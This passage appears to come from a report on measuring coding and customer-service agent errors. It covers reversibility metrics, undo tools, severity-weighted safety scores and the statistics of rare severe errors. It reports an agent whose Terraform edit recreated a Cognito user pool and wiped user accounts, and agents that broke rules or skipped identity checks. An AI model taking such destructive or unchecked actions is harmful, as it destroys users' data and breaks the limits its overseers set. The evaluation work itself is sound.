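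Krakovna and colleagues point out that if the penalty for an action is 1 − *R*, the obvious choice, an agent receives the maximum penalty of 1 whether it breaks one vase or a hundred. A measure of reversibility alone can't show how much was lost, which is also the argument for two grades.

Their solution, *relative reachability*, is the average loss of access across all possible states. Suppose a room contains two vases, each either whole or broken, which makes four possible states. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. If it breaks one, it can reach only two, for a penalty of 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, for a penalty of 0.75. The measure now increases with the amount of damage, but it still ignores value, so a cheap vase counts as much as a priceless one.

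Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility from experience. They trained a model to put randomly chosen events from recorded runs in chronological order. If a glass is always whole first and broken later, the change is probably irreversible. A door is open before it is closed about as often as the reverse, so the order is hard to guess and the change is probably reversible. In a blog post on the work, *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Ferret (2021) suggests that it is better to estimate how easily an action can be reversed than to give a yes-or-no answer.

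This method can only learn from recoveries that appear in the records. If nobody has ever restored a deleted folder, deletion will look irreversible even if a backup exists. *Learning to Undo* (2025) adds that the method compares events within a fixed time window, so it can miss recoveries that take longer.

### Repairs that erase later work

An undo can restore a file's earlier state exactly and still erase legitimate later work. In one test, Waghmare and Sufi edited a file as an agent would, made a legitimate later change to a different paragraph, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a saved copy of the file erased the later change in all four versions of the test. Restoring the copy only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit left both changes in place. Only a three-way merge, which uses the original file to separate the two changes, removed the agent's edit and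 kept the later one. When both changes affected the same line, the merge stopped and left the decision to a person.

The same thing happened with Git and with a database. After a colleague added a commit on top of the agent's, a command that undoes the latest commit removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. Deleting a table the agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent started, but it also deleted a row somebody had since added to the table.

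Raters should therefore compare the repaired state with the state that would exist now if the agent hadn't made the error, not with the state before the error. Krakovna and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for a different reason. If an agent loses reward whenever the starting state becomes unreachable, it has an incentive to stop a diner from eating his sushi, because nobody can restore eaten sushi. Comparing the result with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes that incentive.

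### Disclosed information

Any definition based on returning to an earlier state depends on what the researcher includes in the state. Suppose an agent emails a list of salaries to the wrong colleague, then deletes the message from both mailboxes. If the state consists of the two mailboxes, the agent has undone the error completely, even though the colleague has read the list. In principle, the state could also include what each person knows, but no log records that.

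Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even if the sender can delete the message. A company that uses their system can lower the class of some other actions, for example if it keeps backups, but it can't lower the class of a disclosure.

Deciding what counts as a disclosure is harder. Changing a calendar entry may automatically notify everyone invited, and Waghmare and Sufi's written rules don't count these incidental notices as disclosures. A rater who does count them will find far fewer actions fully reversible. Of the 150 tools in their review, 31 were in the class for exact restoration under the draft labels, but only two were under the reviewed ratings. The disagreements were partly about whether outsiders would see the change and partly about who could make the repair.

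The mathematical definition also omits two of the five questions unless the researcher adds them. It covers only what the agent itself can do, so a folder that only an administrator can restore counts as lost. It accounts for deadlines only if the state includes the time left before the recycle bin is emptied.

### Where the damage fell

If outsiders make errors harder to undo, the hardest cases should involve damage outside the developer's own project. The location labels that Tang and colleagues gave to damaging episodes fit this. Of the 11 hard-to-reverse episodes, 45% affected *external state*, such as code on a remote server, a live website or an outside service. Only 3% of the 1,361 easily reversed episodes did. Their percentages imply these counts:

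| Most external location of the damage | Easily reversed | Hard to reverse | Share hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code the agent was working on | 1,039 | 1 | 0.1% |
| The rest of the project, including its Git history | 250 | 4 | 1.6% |
| The computer's settings and installed tools | 28 | 1 | 3% |
| External state | 44 | 5 | 10% |

Developers could easily reverse even external damage in about nine cases out of ten. The remaining 10% is an imprecise estimate because it is based on five episodes, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 22%. The same model labelled severity and location in a single reading, so it may have been more likely to label damage hard to reverse when it was external. Its location labels matched the researchers' in 86% of 29 episodes, a higher rate than for its severity labels.

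The destroyed user accounts mentioned earlier were one of the five external cases. A developer wanted to let people log in without a password. The accounts were in a user pool in Cognito, Amazon's service for managing logins. The developer managed Cognito through Terraform, a tool that changes cloud services to match a configuration file. Terraform can make some changes only by deleting the existing pool and creating a new, empty one.

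The agent's first edit recreated the pool and, according to the developer, wiped out the user data. After the error message about the second change, the agent replied that it needed to stop touching the pool's configuration entirely. The developer reverted the code, had to recover the accounts by hand, and told the agent to plan a safe recovery without making more changes.

One revert restored the configuration file but not the accounts, which were not in that file, so a rater who looked only at the code would have wrongly called this error easy to undo. "Hard to reverse" is a reasonable label, but "permanent" would be a guess because the conversation doesn't show whether there was a backup or how many accounts the developer recovered.

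### The type of action and its outcome

Reversibility can describe a type of action, which a rater can judge beforehand, or a particular outcome, which becomes clear only afterwards. Waghmare and Sufi classify types, and suggest how much freedom an agent should have with each:

| Class | What a successful call leaves behind | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | No change | Act freely |
| R1 | A change that the agent can restore exactly | Act, then tell the user |
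| R2 | A change that a further action can make good at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | A change that needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort to repair | Ask every time |
| R4 | A disclosure or permanent loss | Never act without approval |

Anthropic's 0.8% figure for irreversible tool calls is also based on the type of action, since Claude judged each call from its context and not from what happened afterwards. The figure therefore includes irreversible actions that were intended. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of breaking eggs to make an omelette.

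An action's outcome can be more or less reversible than is normal for its type. A deleted folder can normally be restored if the company makes backups, but the deletion is permanent if the backups stopped running in March. Sending an email is normally irreversible, though one sent to a mistyped address may bounce back unread. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 calls, of which eight correctly send emails and two delete folders by mistake, and one of those folders has no backup. Calls of a normally irreversible type make up 0.8% of the total, but the rate of irreversible errors is 0.1%, and that one error came from a normally reversible type.

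Approval rules have to use the type of action, because nobody knows the outcome yet, but error counts should use the outcome. If a user doesn't discover that a file was deleted until its 30 days in the recycle bin have passed, the rater should record that the loss is permanent but was reversible for the first 30 days. Recording the 30-day window helps a company decide how often to check its agents' work.

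*Revisable by Design* (2026) extends the idea of types to whole tasks. It gives each task a *reversibility ratio* between 0 and 1, which depends on the tools involved and is known before the agent starts. The ratio could help describe the mix of tasks behind an error rate, but it can't replace a grade for each error.

### Undo tools for agents

Several recent systems let agents return to an earlier point. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working context and computing environment to a checkpoint, and keeps a memory of failed attempts for the agent to use. It also describes DeltaBox, which restores the files and running programs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. These tools suit errors in code and files, which made up most of the damage Tang and colleagues found, but restoring a sandbox doesn't recall a sent email.

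*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep running and remember earlier work, describes rollback as the rarest capability in the systems it covers. Undoing effects outside the system, such as payments and deletions, is rarer still.

Another approach is to check whether an action can be undone before the agent takes it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) wrote down by hand how each tool's effects could be reversed, if at all. Their program uses this list to look for a way to reverse a proposed action, then scores the reversal from 0 to 1. An exact reversal can score 1, compensation scores less because some effects remain, and an external side effect scores 0. The overall score is that of the lowest-scoring step, and the program blocks any action below 0.80. For example, if cancelling a booking loses a quarter of its value, the booking scores at most 0.75 and the program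 blocks it.

Kang and colleagues tested this in simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, using six models. The average task score rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and setting. Four of the six models improved on the airline tasks, by 0.11 to 0.18, but five scored lower on the shop tasks. The two models with the highest initial scores did worse in five of their six combinations. A likely reason is that the customer needed many of the blocked actions. The task score doesn't measure how much harm the blocking prevented. Kang and colleagues also stress that finding a possible way to undo an action doesn't prove that it will work.

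Undo tools also affect comparisons over time. If a company starts saving hourly copies of its files in June, its agents may delete as many folders by mistake in July as they did in May, yet staff will be able to restore far more of them. A company that reports only hard-to-reverse errors should also report when its backups changed. Otherwise, readers will credit its agents with an improvement that came from the backups.

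## Combining frequency and severity when severe errors are rare

Most buyers would rather have one number than a table of error rates and severity grades. The obvious way to produce one is to multiply the error rate by the average severity. The result depends on how many small errors the publisher treats as equal to one large one. The most severe errors are also so rare that their frequency is hard to estimate.

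### A score that multiplies the two

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve metrics for agents, two of which concern safety. *Compliance* is the share of tasks in which the agent broke none of a list of rules:

$$S_{\text{comp}} = \frac{\text{tasks without a violation}}{\text{all tasks}}$$

The *harm score* covers only the tasks with a violation. Each of these gets a weight *w* for its worst violation, which is 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high:

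$$S_{\text{harm}} = 1 - (\text{average } w \text{ over tasks with a violation})$$

The safety score is one minus the product of the violation rate and the average weight:

$$S_{\text{safety}} = 1 - (1 - S_{\text{comp}})(1 - S_{\text{harm}})$$

Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 10 of 100 tasks, eight times at low severity and twice at high. Compliance is 0.9. The average severity weight of the violations is (8 × 0.25 + 2 × 1) / 10, or 0.4, so the harm score is 0.6. The safety score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.96.

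Only the worst violation in a task counts, so ten minor violations can't outweigh a severe one. But this also means that a task with two severe violations counts the same as a task with one.

A violation is not always a consequential error. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that skips an identity check for a caller who really is the account holder. They count this as a violation because an impostor could exploit the same shortcut. The counting rule used here would exclude it because no one was harmed or had to fix anything.

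### What the scores show for 15 models

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In GAIA, an agent answers questions by browsing the web and reading files. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used 26 of its airline tasks after other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24. Newer models broke the rules much less often. The most common violation on τ-bench was charging or refunding the wrong amount, and high-severity violations were rare.

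The Princeton group also publishes a results page for each model. *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)* covers one of the oldest models, while *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* cover two newer ones.

| Model | Compliance | Harm score | Average weight of a violation | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.359 | 0.300 | 0.700 | 0.551 |
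| GPT-5.2 | 0.949 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0.968 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.936 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.962 |

The two newer models improved on Claude 3 Haiku almost entirely by breaking rules less often. They broke a rule in 5% or 6% of runs, compared with 64% for Claude 3 Haiku, but their violations were almost as serious, with an average weight of about 0.6 compared with 0.70.

The two newer models probably differ by a single run. The published percentages fit 78 runs for each of the three models, or three per task, although the paper describes five per task. If so, GPT-5.2 broke a rule in four runs and GPT-5.5 in five. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's violation rate would be about 2% to 14%, so the test can't show which model is safer.

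Harm scores are even less stable because they depend only on the few runs with violations. Princeton's *Safety on GAIA*, an earlier set of results, includes eight agents whose compliance rounds to 1.00. Three of them have a harm score of 1.00, which an agent would get with no violations. One has 0.75, which it would get with one low-severity violation, and four have 0.50, which each would get with one medium-severity violation.

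The scale also has no harm scores between 0.75 and 1.00, because the smallest weight is 0.25 and only an agent with no violations gets 1.00. This affects Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which appears to average each agent's scores on the two benchmarks. Its highest harm score is 0.88, which is what 1.00 on one benchmark and 0.75 on the other would give. An agent can therefore raise its average harm score a great deal by having no violations on GAIA, even though the metric is meant to measure severity separately from frequency.

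Rabanser and colleagues describe the harm scores as generally high, but 10 of the 15 agents in the tracker score 0.50 or lower. For those agents, the average violation has at least the medium weight.

### Equal scores for unequal agents

Suppose agent P commits a low-severity violation, weighted 0.25, in 10% of its tasks, and agent Q commits a high-severity violation, weighted 1, in 2.5%. Both have a safety score of 0.975 (1 − 0.1 × 0.25 for P and 1 − 0.025 × 1 for Q). But if a low-severity violation is a misnamed folder and a high-severity one is a deleted database, almost everyone would prefer P.

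Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for a similar reason. That score averages the other three dimensions they measure: consistency, robustness and predictability. Including safety could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1%. But the safety score is also an average, so it has the same weakness. The agent in their example would score 0.99 on safety, the same as one that commits a low-severity violation in 4% of tasks.

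The rarer severe errors are, the less they affect a weighted total. The episodes that Tang and colleagues graded add up to about 4,338 points if extra effort or lost trust is weighted 0.25, easily reversed damage 0.5, and damage that is hard to reverse 1. The hard-to-reverse episodes contribute 11 of those points, so doubling their number would raise the total by 0.25%.

### What the weights assume

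The labels "low", "medium" and "high" only put errors in order of severity. Any three increasing numbers would fit that order, so choosing the numbers is a value judgement about how many errors at one level are as bad as one error at the next. If low-severity violations have a weight of 0.25 and high-severity violations have a weight of 1, four low-severity violations count as much as one high-severity violation.

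Changing this exchange rate can change which agent scores better. In the table, a high-severity violation always has a weight of 1, and the other weight varies.

| Weight of a low-severity violation | Agent P's safety score | Agent Q's safety score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.950 | 0.975 |
| 0.25 | 0.975 | 0.975 |
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.975 |

P's low-severity violations are four times as frequent as Q's high-severity ones, so P scores better whenever the publisher considers one of Q's violations worse than four of P's. Observing the agents' behaviour can't show whether it is worse.

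A second judgement comes earlier, when raters or their software sort errors into the levels. In Rabanser and colleagues' study, GPT-4o gave each error a severity from 0 to 10 and a label. Its instructions described 3.5 to 5.5 as medium, 6 to 8 as high and 8.5 to 10 as critical. But when the team converted these scores to weights, it treated 1.5 to 5.5 as low, 5.5 to 8 as medium and anything above 8 as high. For example, exposing personal data was "high" in the instructions but would usually receive the medium weight of 0.5.

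If the team had kept the original labels and given both "high" and "critical" a weight of 1, GPT-5.5's safety score would have fallen from 0.962 to between 0.936 and 0.955 with no change in the model's behavior. This range assumes that the model broke a rule in five of 78 runs.

Safety engineers have argued about similar choices in *risk matrices*, which are grids with bands of frequency along one side, bands of severity along the other, and a rating such as "low risk" or "high risk" in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that a matrix can give the higher rating to the smaller risk. He also found that typical matrices can reliably rank only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. They do worst when frequent hazards are mild and rare ones severe, and can then be less accurate than choosing at random.

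Agents' errors tend to follow that pattern. Suppose a matrix has one frequency band for errors in under 1% of tasks, another for 1% to 10%, and a single severity band for losses between $100 and $10,000. One error occurs in 0.9% of tasks and costs $9,000, and another occurs in 2% and costs $150. Both are in the same severity band, so the matrix gives the second error the same rating or a higher one. But the first error costs an average of $81 per task, and the second costs $3.

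A weighted score avoids the frequency bands but keeps the severity bands, so it would give the $150 error and the $9,000 error the same weight. It would also give the same weight to losses of $1 million and $100 million if both were at the top level.

Measuring harm in money or hours of repair work removes the need for arbitrary weights, because amounts of either can be added directly. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors that each take ten minutes to fix and one that takes 200 hours. The total is about 217 hours, and the single error accounts for 92% of it. Such a total is hard to estimate, however, because it depends heavily on whether one rare event occurred during the measurement period. It also can't include a death or a leaked medical record unless somebody puts a price on it.

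### A separate rate for each level

The alternative is to publish a rate for each severity level and not combine them. For Tang and colleagues' sessions, the three rates are:

| Severity | Episodes | Episodes per 10,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Effort or trust cost only | about 14,587 | 7,090 |
| Damage, easily reversed | 1,361 | 662 |
| Damage, hard to reverse | 11 | 5.3 |

If hard-to-reverse episodes became twice as common, the rate in the last row would double. Readers can combine the three rates into a total using their own weights, but they couldn't recover the three rates from a single score.

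Rabanser and colleagues explain that when aviation regulators certify aircraft, they sort failures into four classes, from minor to catastrophic, and set a target probability for each. The target for catastrophic failures is below one in a billion flight hours. A manufacturer can't make up for missing that target by reducing minor faults.

A company could set limits for its agents in the same way. For example, it could allow 5 errors per 100 tasks for errors an employee can fix within an hour, and 1 per 10,000 tasks for errors that take more than a week to fix. An agent would have to meet both limits. Choosing the limits still involves value judgements, but these are visible and the company can make them before it sees any results.

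If P makes more small errors and Q makes more large ones, separate rates don't show which is better, and the buyer has to decide which errors matter more. Splitting errors into levels also leaves fewer in each, and two raters may put the same error at neighbouring levels. Cumulative rates, such as the rate of errors at "level 2 or above", help with these two problems because each rate includes more errors and has only one boundary on which raters can disagree.

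### How precise a count of eleven can be

Eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in 20,574 sessions is a rate of 5.3 per 10,000. The count would vary by chance even if the underlying risk stayed the same. If every session has the same small risk and sessions are independent, the count approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for rare events.

The 95% confidence interval covers the expected counts that are reasonably compatible with seeing 11. It runs from 5.5, where the chance of seeing 11 or more is 2.5%, to 19.7, where the chance of seeing 11 or fewer is 2.5%. Dividing both by 20,574 sessions gives an interval of about 2.7 to 9.6 per 10,000 sessions. The upper end is more than three times the lower end, even though the data come from one of the largest public collections of coding-agent sessions.

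For the 1,361 easily reversed episodes, the same method gives 626 to 698 per 10,000 sessions, within about 6% of the estimate. Reporting both rates to the same number of digits makes them look equally reliable.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes even more data. Suppose a new version halves the true rate of hard-to-reverse errors, from 5.3 to 2.7 per 10,000 sessions. To have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 5% significance level, a developer would need almost 90,000 sessions of each version.

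### What a clean record proves

A developer may report that an agent caused no severe errors at all in testing. That doesn't mean the rate is zero. If the true chance of a severe error is *p* per session, the chance of *n* sessions in a row without one is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}$$

The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring. Setting the expression to 0.05 gives *np* = −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, so

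$$p_{\text{upper}} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 300 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean sessions. If severe errors do occur, the requirement increases:

| Severe errors observed | Sessions needed to show a rate below 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 |
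| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The developer should choose the number of sessions in advance. Extending a test after each bad result until the numbers look acceptable makes it easier for an unsafe agent to pass.

Agents that meet the requirement can also fail this test. If an agent's true rate is 1 in 20,000, half the maximum allowed, it has a 22% chance of completing 30,000 sessions without a severe error. An agent with a rate of 1 in 100,000 has a 74% chance.

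A team that runs 500 sessions a day would need 60 days to reach 30,000, and the agent may change during that time. Pan and colleagues argue that engineers have to retest the affected parts whenever a prompt, model, tool or workflow changes, because the earlier evidence may no longer hold. The test sessions also need a realistic mix of cases.

Testing alone is impractical for verifying the strictest failure rates. By the rule of three, showing that catastrophic failures occur at most once per billion flight hours would take three billion hours without one. Nuclear engineers therefore model the ways a plant could fail and estimate the probability of each. Rabanser and colleagues point out that the classical methods assume an agreed definition of failure and a known range of operating conditions, and that neither exists yet for AI agents.

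### How clustering shrinks a sample

The calculations so far treat every session or tool call as independent, but the evidence on neighbouring sessions showed that errors cluster. Clustered observations provide less information than the same number of independent ones, because a second call in a session with a broken setup partly repeats what the first call showed.

To calculate how much information is lost, give each call a value of 1 if it is an error and 0 if it isn't. Let σ² be the variance of one call and ρ the correlation between two calls in the same session. For a session with *m* calls, the variance of the number of errors is

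$$m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2 = m\sigma^2\,[1 + (m-1)\rho]$$

The first term is the variance if the calls are independent. The second comes from the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs of calls, each of which adds ρσ². The expression in square brackets is the *design effect*. Dividing the number of calls by it gives the *effective sample size*, the number of independent calls that would give an equally precise estimate.

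Sessions in the first release of SWE-chat average 59 calls. At that length, a correlation of 0.05 between calls in the same session gives a design effect of 1 + 58 × 0.05, or 3.9. The release's 355,000 calls would then provide as much information as about 91,000 independent calls. To show an error rate below 1 in 10,000 calls, a developer would need roughly 117,000 error-free calls, instead of the 30,000 needed if calls were independent.

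The correlation of 0.05 is only an illustration, and it is fairly strong for rare errors. If 1 in 1,000 calls is an error, this correlation means that when one call in a session is an error, any other call in that session has about a 5% chance of being one too.

Uneven session lengths make the loss larger. In the earlier example with the same mean, a tenth of the sessions had 500 calls and the rest had 10, so the average call shares its session with about 424 others instead of 58. With the same correlation, the design effect is about 22.

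Sessions cluster within repositories too. Tang and colleagues' dataset averages 12.6 sessions per repository. If the correlation between sessions in the same repository were 0.05, the design effect would be about 1.6, and the interval for hard-to-reverse episodes would widen from 2.7–9.6 to roughly 2–11 per 10,000 sessions.

Developers who rerun a small set of tasks face a stricter limit. Suppose a team runs each of the 26 airline tasks more than a thousand times, for a total of 30,000 runs. If the correlation between runs of the same task is 0.05, the effective sample size is only about 510, and more repeats could never raise it above 520 (26 / 0.05). If no run had a severe error, the team could conclude that the severe error rate on airline tasks in general is below about 0.6%, whereas 30,000 independent runs would support a bound of 1 in 10,000. The team would learn more from new tasks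 than from more runs of the same ones.

Publishers can estimate the effect of clustering from their own records. Pan and colleagues note that counts of failures in the field often vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts, and suggest a *quasi-Poisson* correction. Suppose a company records 0, 0, 6, 0, 1, 0, 5 and 0 errors in eight successive weeks. The mean is 1.5 and the variance is 6.3. The mean and variance would be about equal if the errors were independent and the weeks equally busy. Here the variance is 4.2 times the mean, so the correction widens the company's confidence interval by a factor of √4.2, or about 2. If the company has only a handful of severe errors, it can't calculate this ratio reliably for them. It may have to use the ratio for milder errors, though severe ones could cluster differently.

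### False alarms among severe cases

Besides sampling error, a small count is vulnerable to mistakes by the judge. The judge that Tang and colleagues used labelled 16,118 episodes and gave the most severe label to 11. A judge that wrongly gave that label to just 0.1% of the episodes would produce about 16 false cases. This judge's false-alarm rate must therefore have been below 0.1%, but several or even all of the 11 could still be mistakes.

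The same 0.1% hardly matters for a common label. Sixteen false cases would change the count of easily reversed episodes by about 1%.

The researchers' check of 100 random episodes can't detect this problem either. Only 0.07% of episodes are labelled hard to reverse, so a sample of 100 has about a 7% chance of including even one. And even if the check had found no false severe labels, the false-alarm rate could still be up to 3% by the rule of three, which would mean more than 480 episodes in the full dataset.

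False alarms also make agents look more alike. Suppose one agent causes 5 severe errors in 10,000 sessions and another causes 1, and the judge adds 10 false alarms to each count. The published counts would be 15 and 11. The second agent would appear to cause 27% fewer severe errors, when it actually causes 80% fewer.

A person should therefore review every case that a model judge labels as severe. This takes little time because the cases are rare. At half an hour each, 11 cases take less than a day. The reviewer can also look for facts missing from the log, such as whether there was a backup. In Rabanser and colleagues' results, GPT-5.5 had about five runs with violations, which one person could check in an afternoon. They acknowledge that using a language model as the judge raises its own reliability concerns.

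Reviewing only the cases the judge graded as severe won't find severe cases it graded too low. Those are most likely to be one level down, which in this dataset means among the 1,361 easily reversed episodes. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 of these at random and finds that all the labels are correct. The other 1,061 could still include as many as 12 hard-to-reverse cases, more than the judge found in the whole dataset. Each of the 12 would have had a 78% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing them all is about 5% (0.78^12). At five minutes an episode, one person could check all 1,361 in about three weeks.
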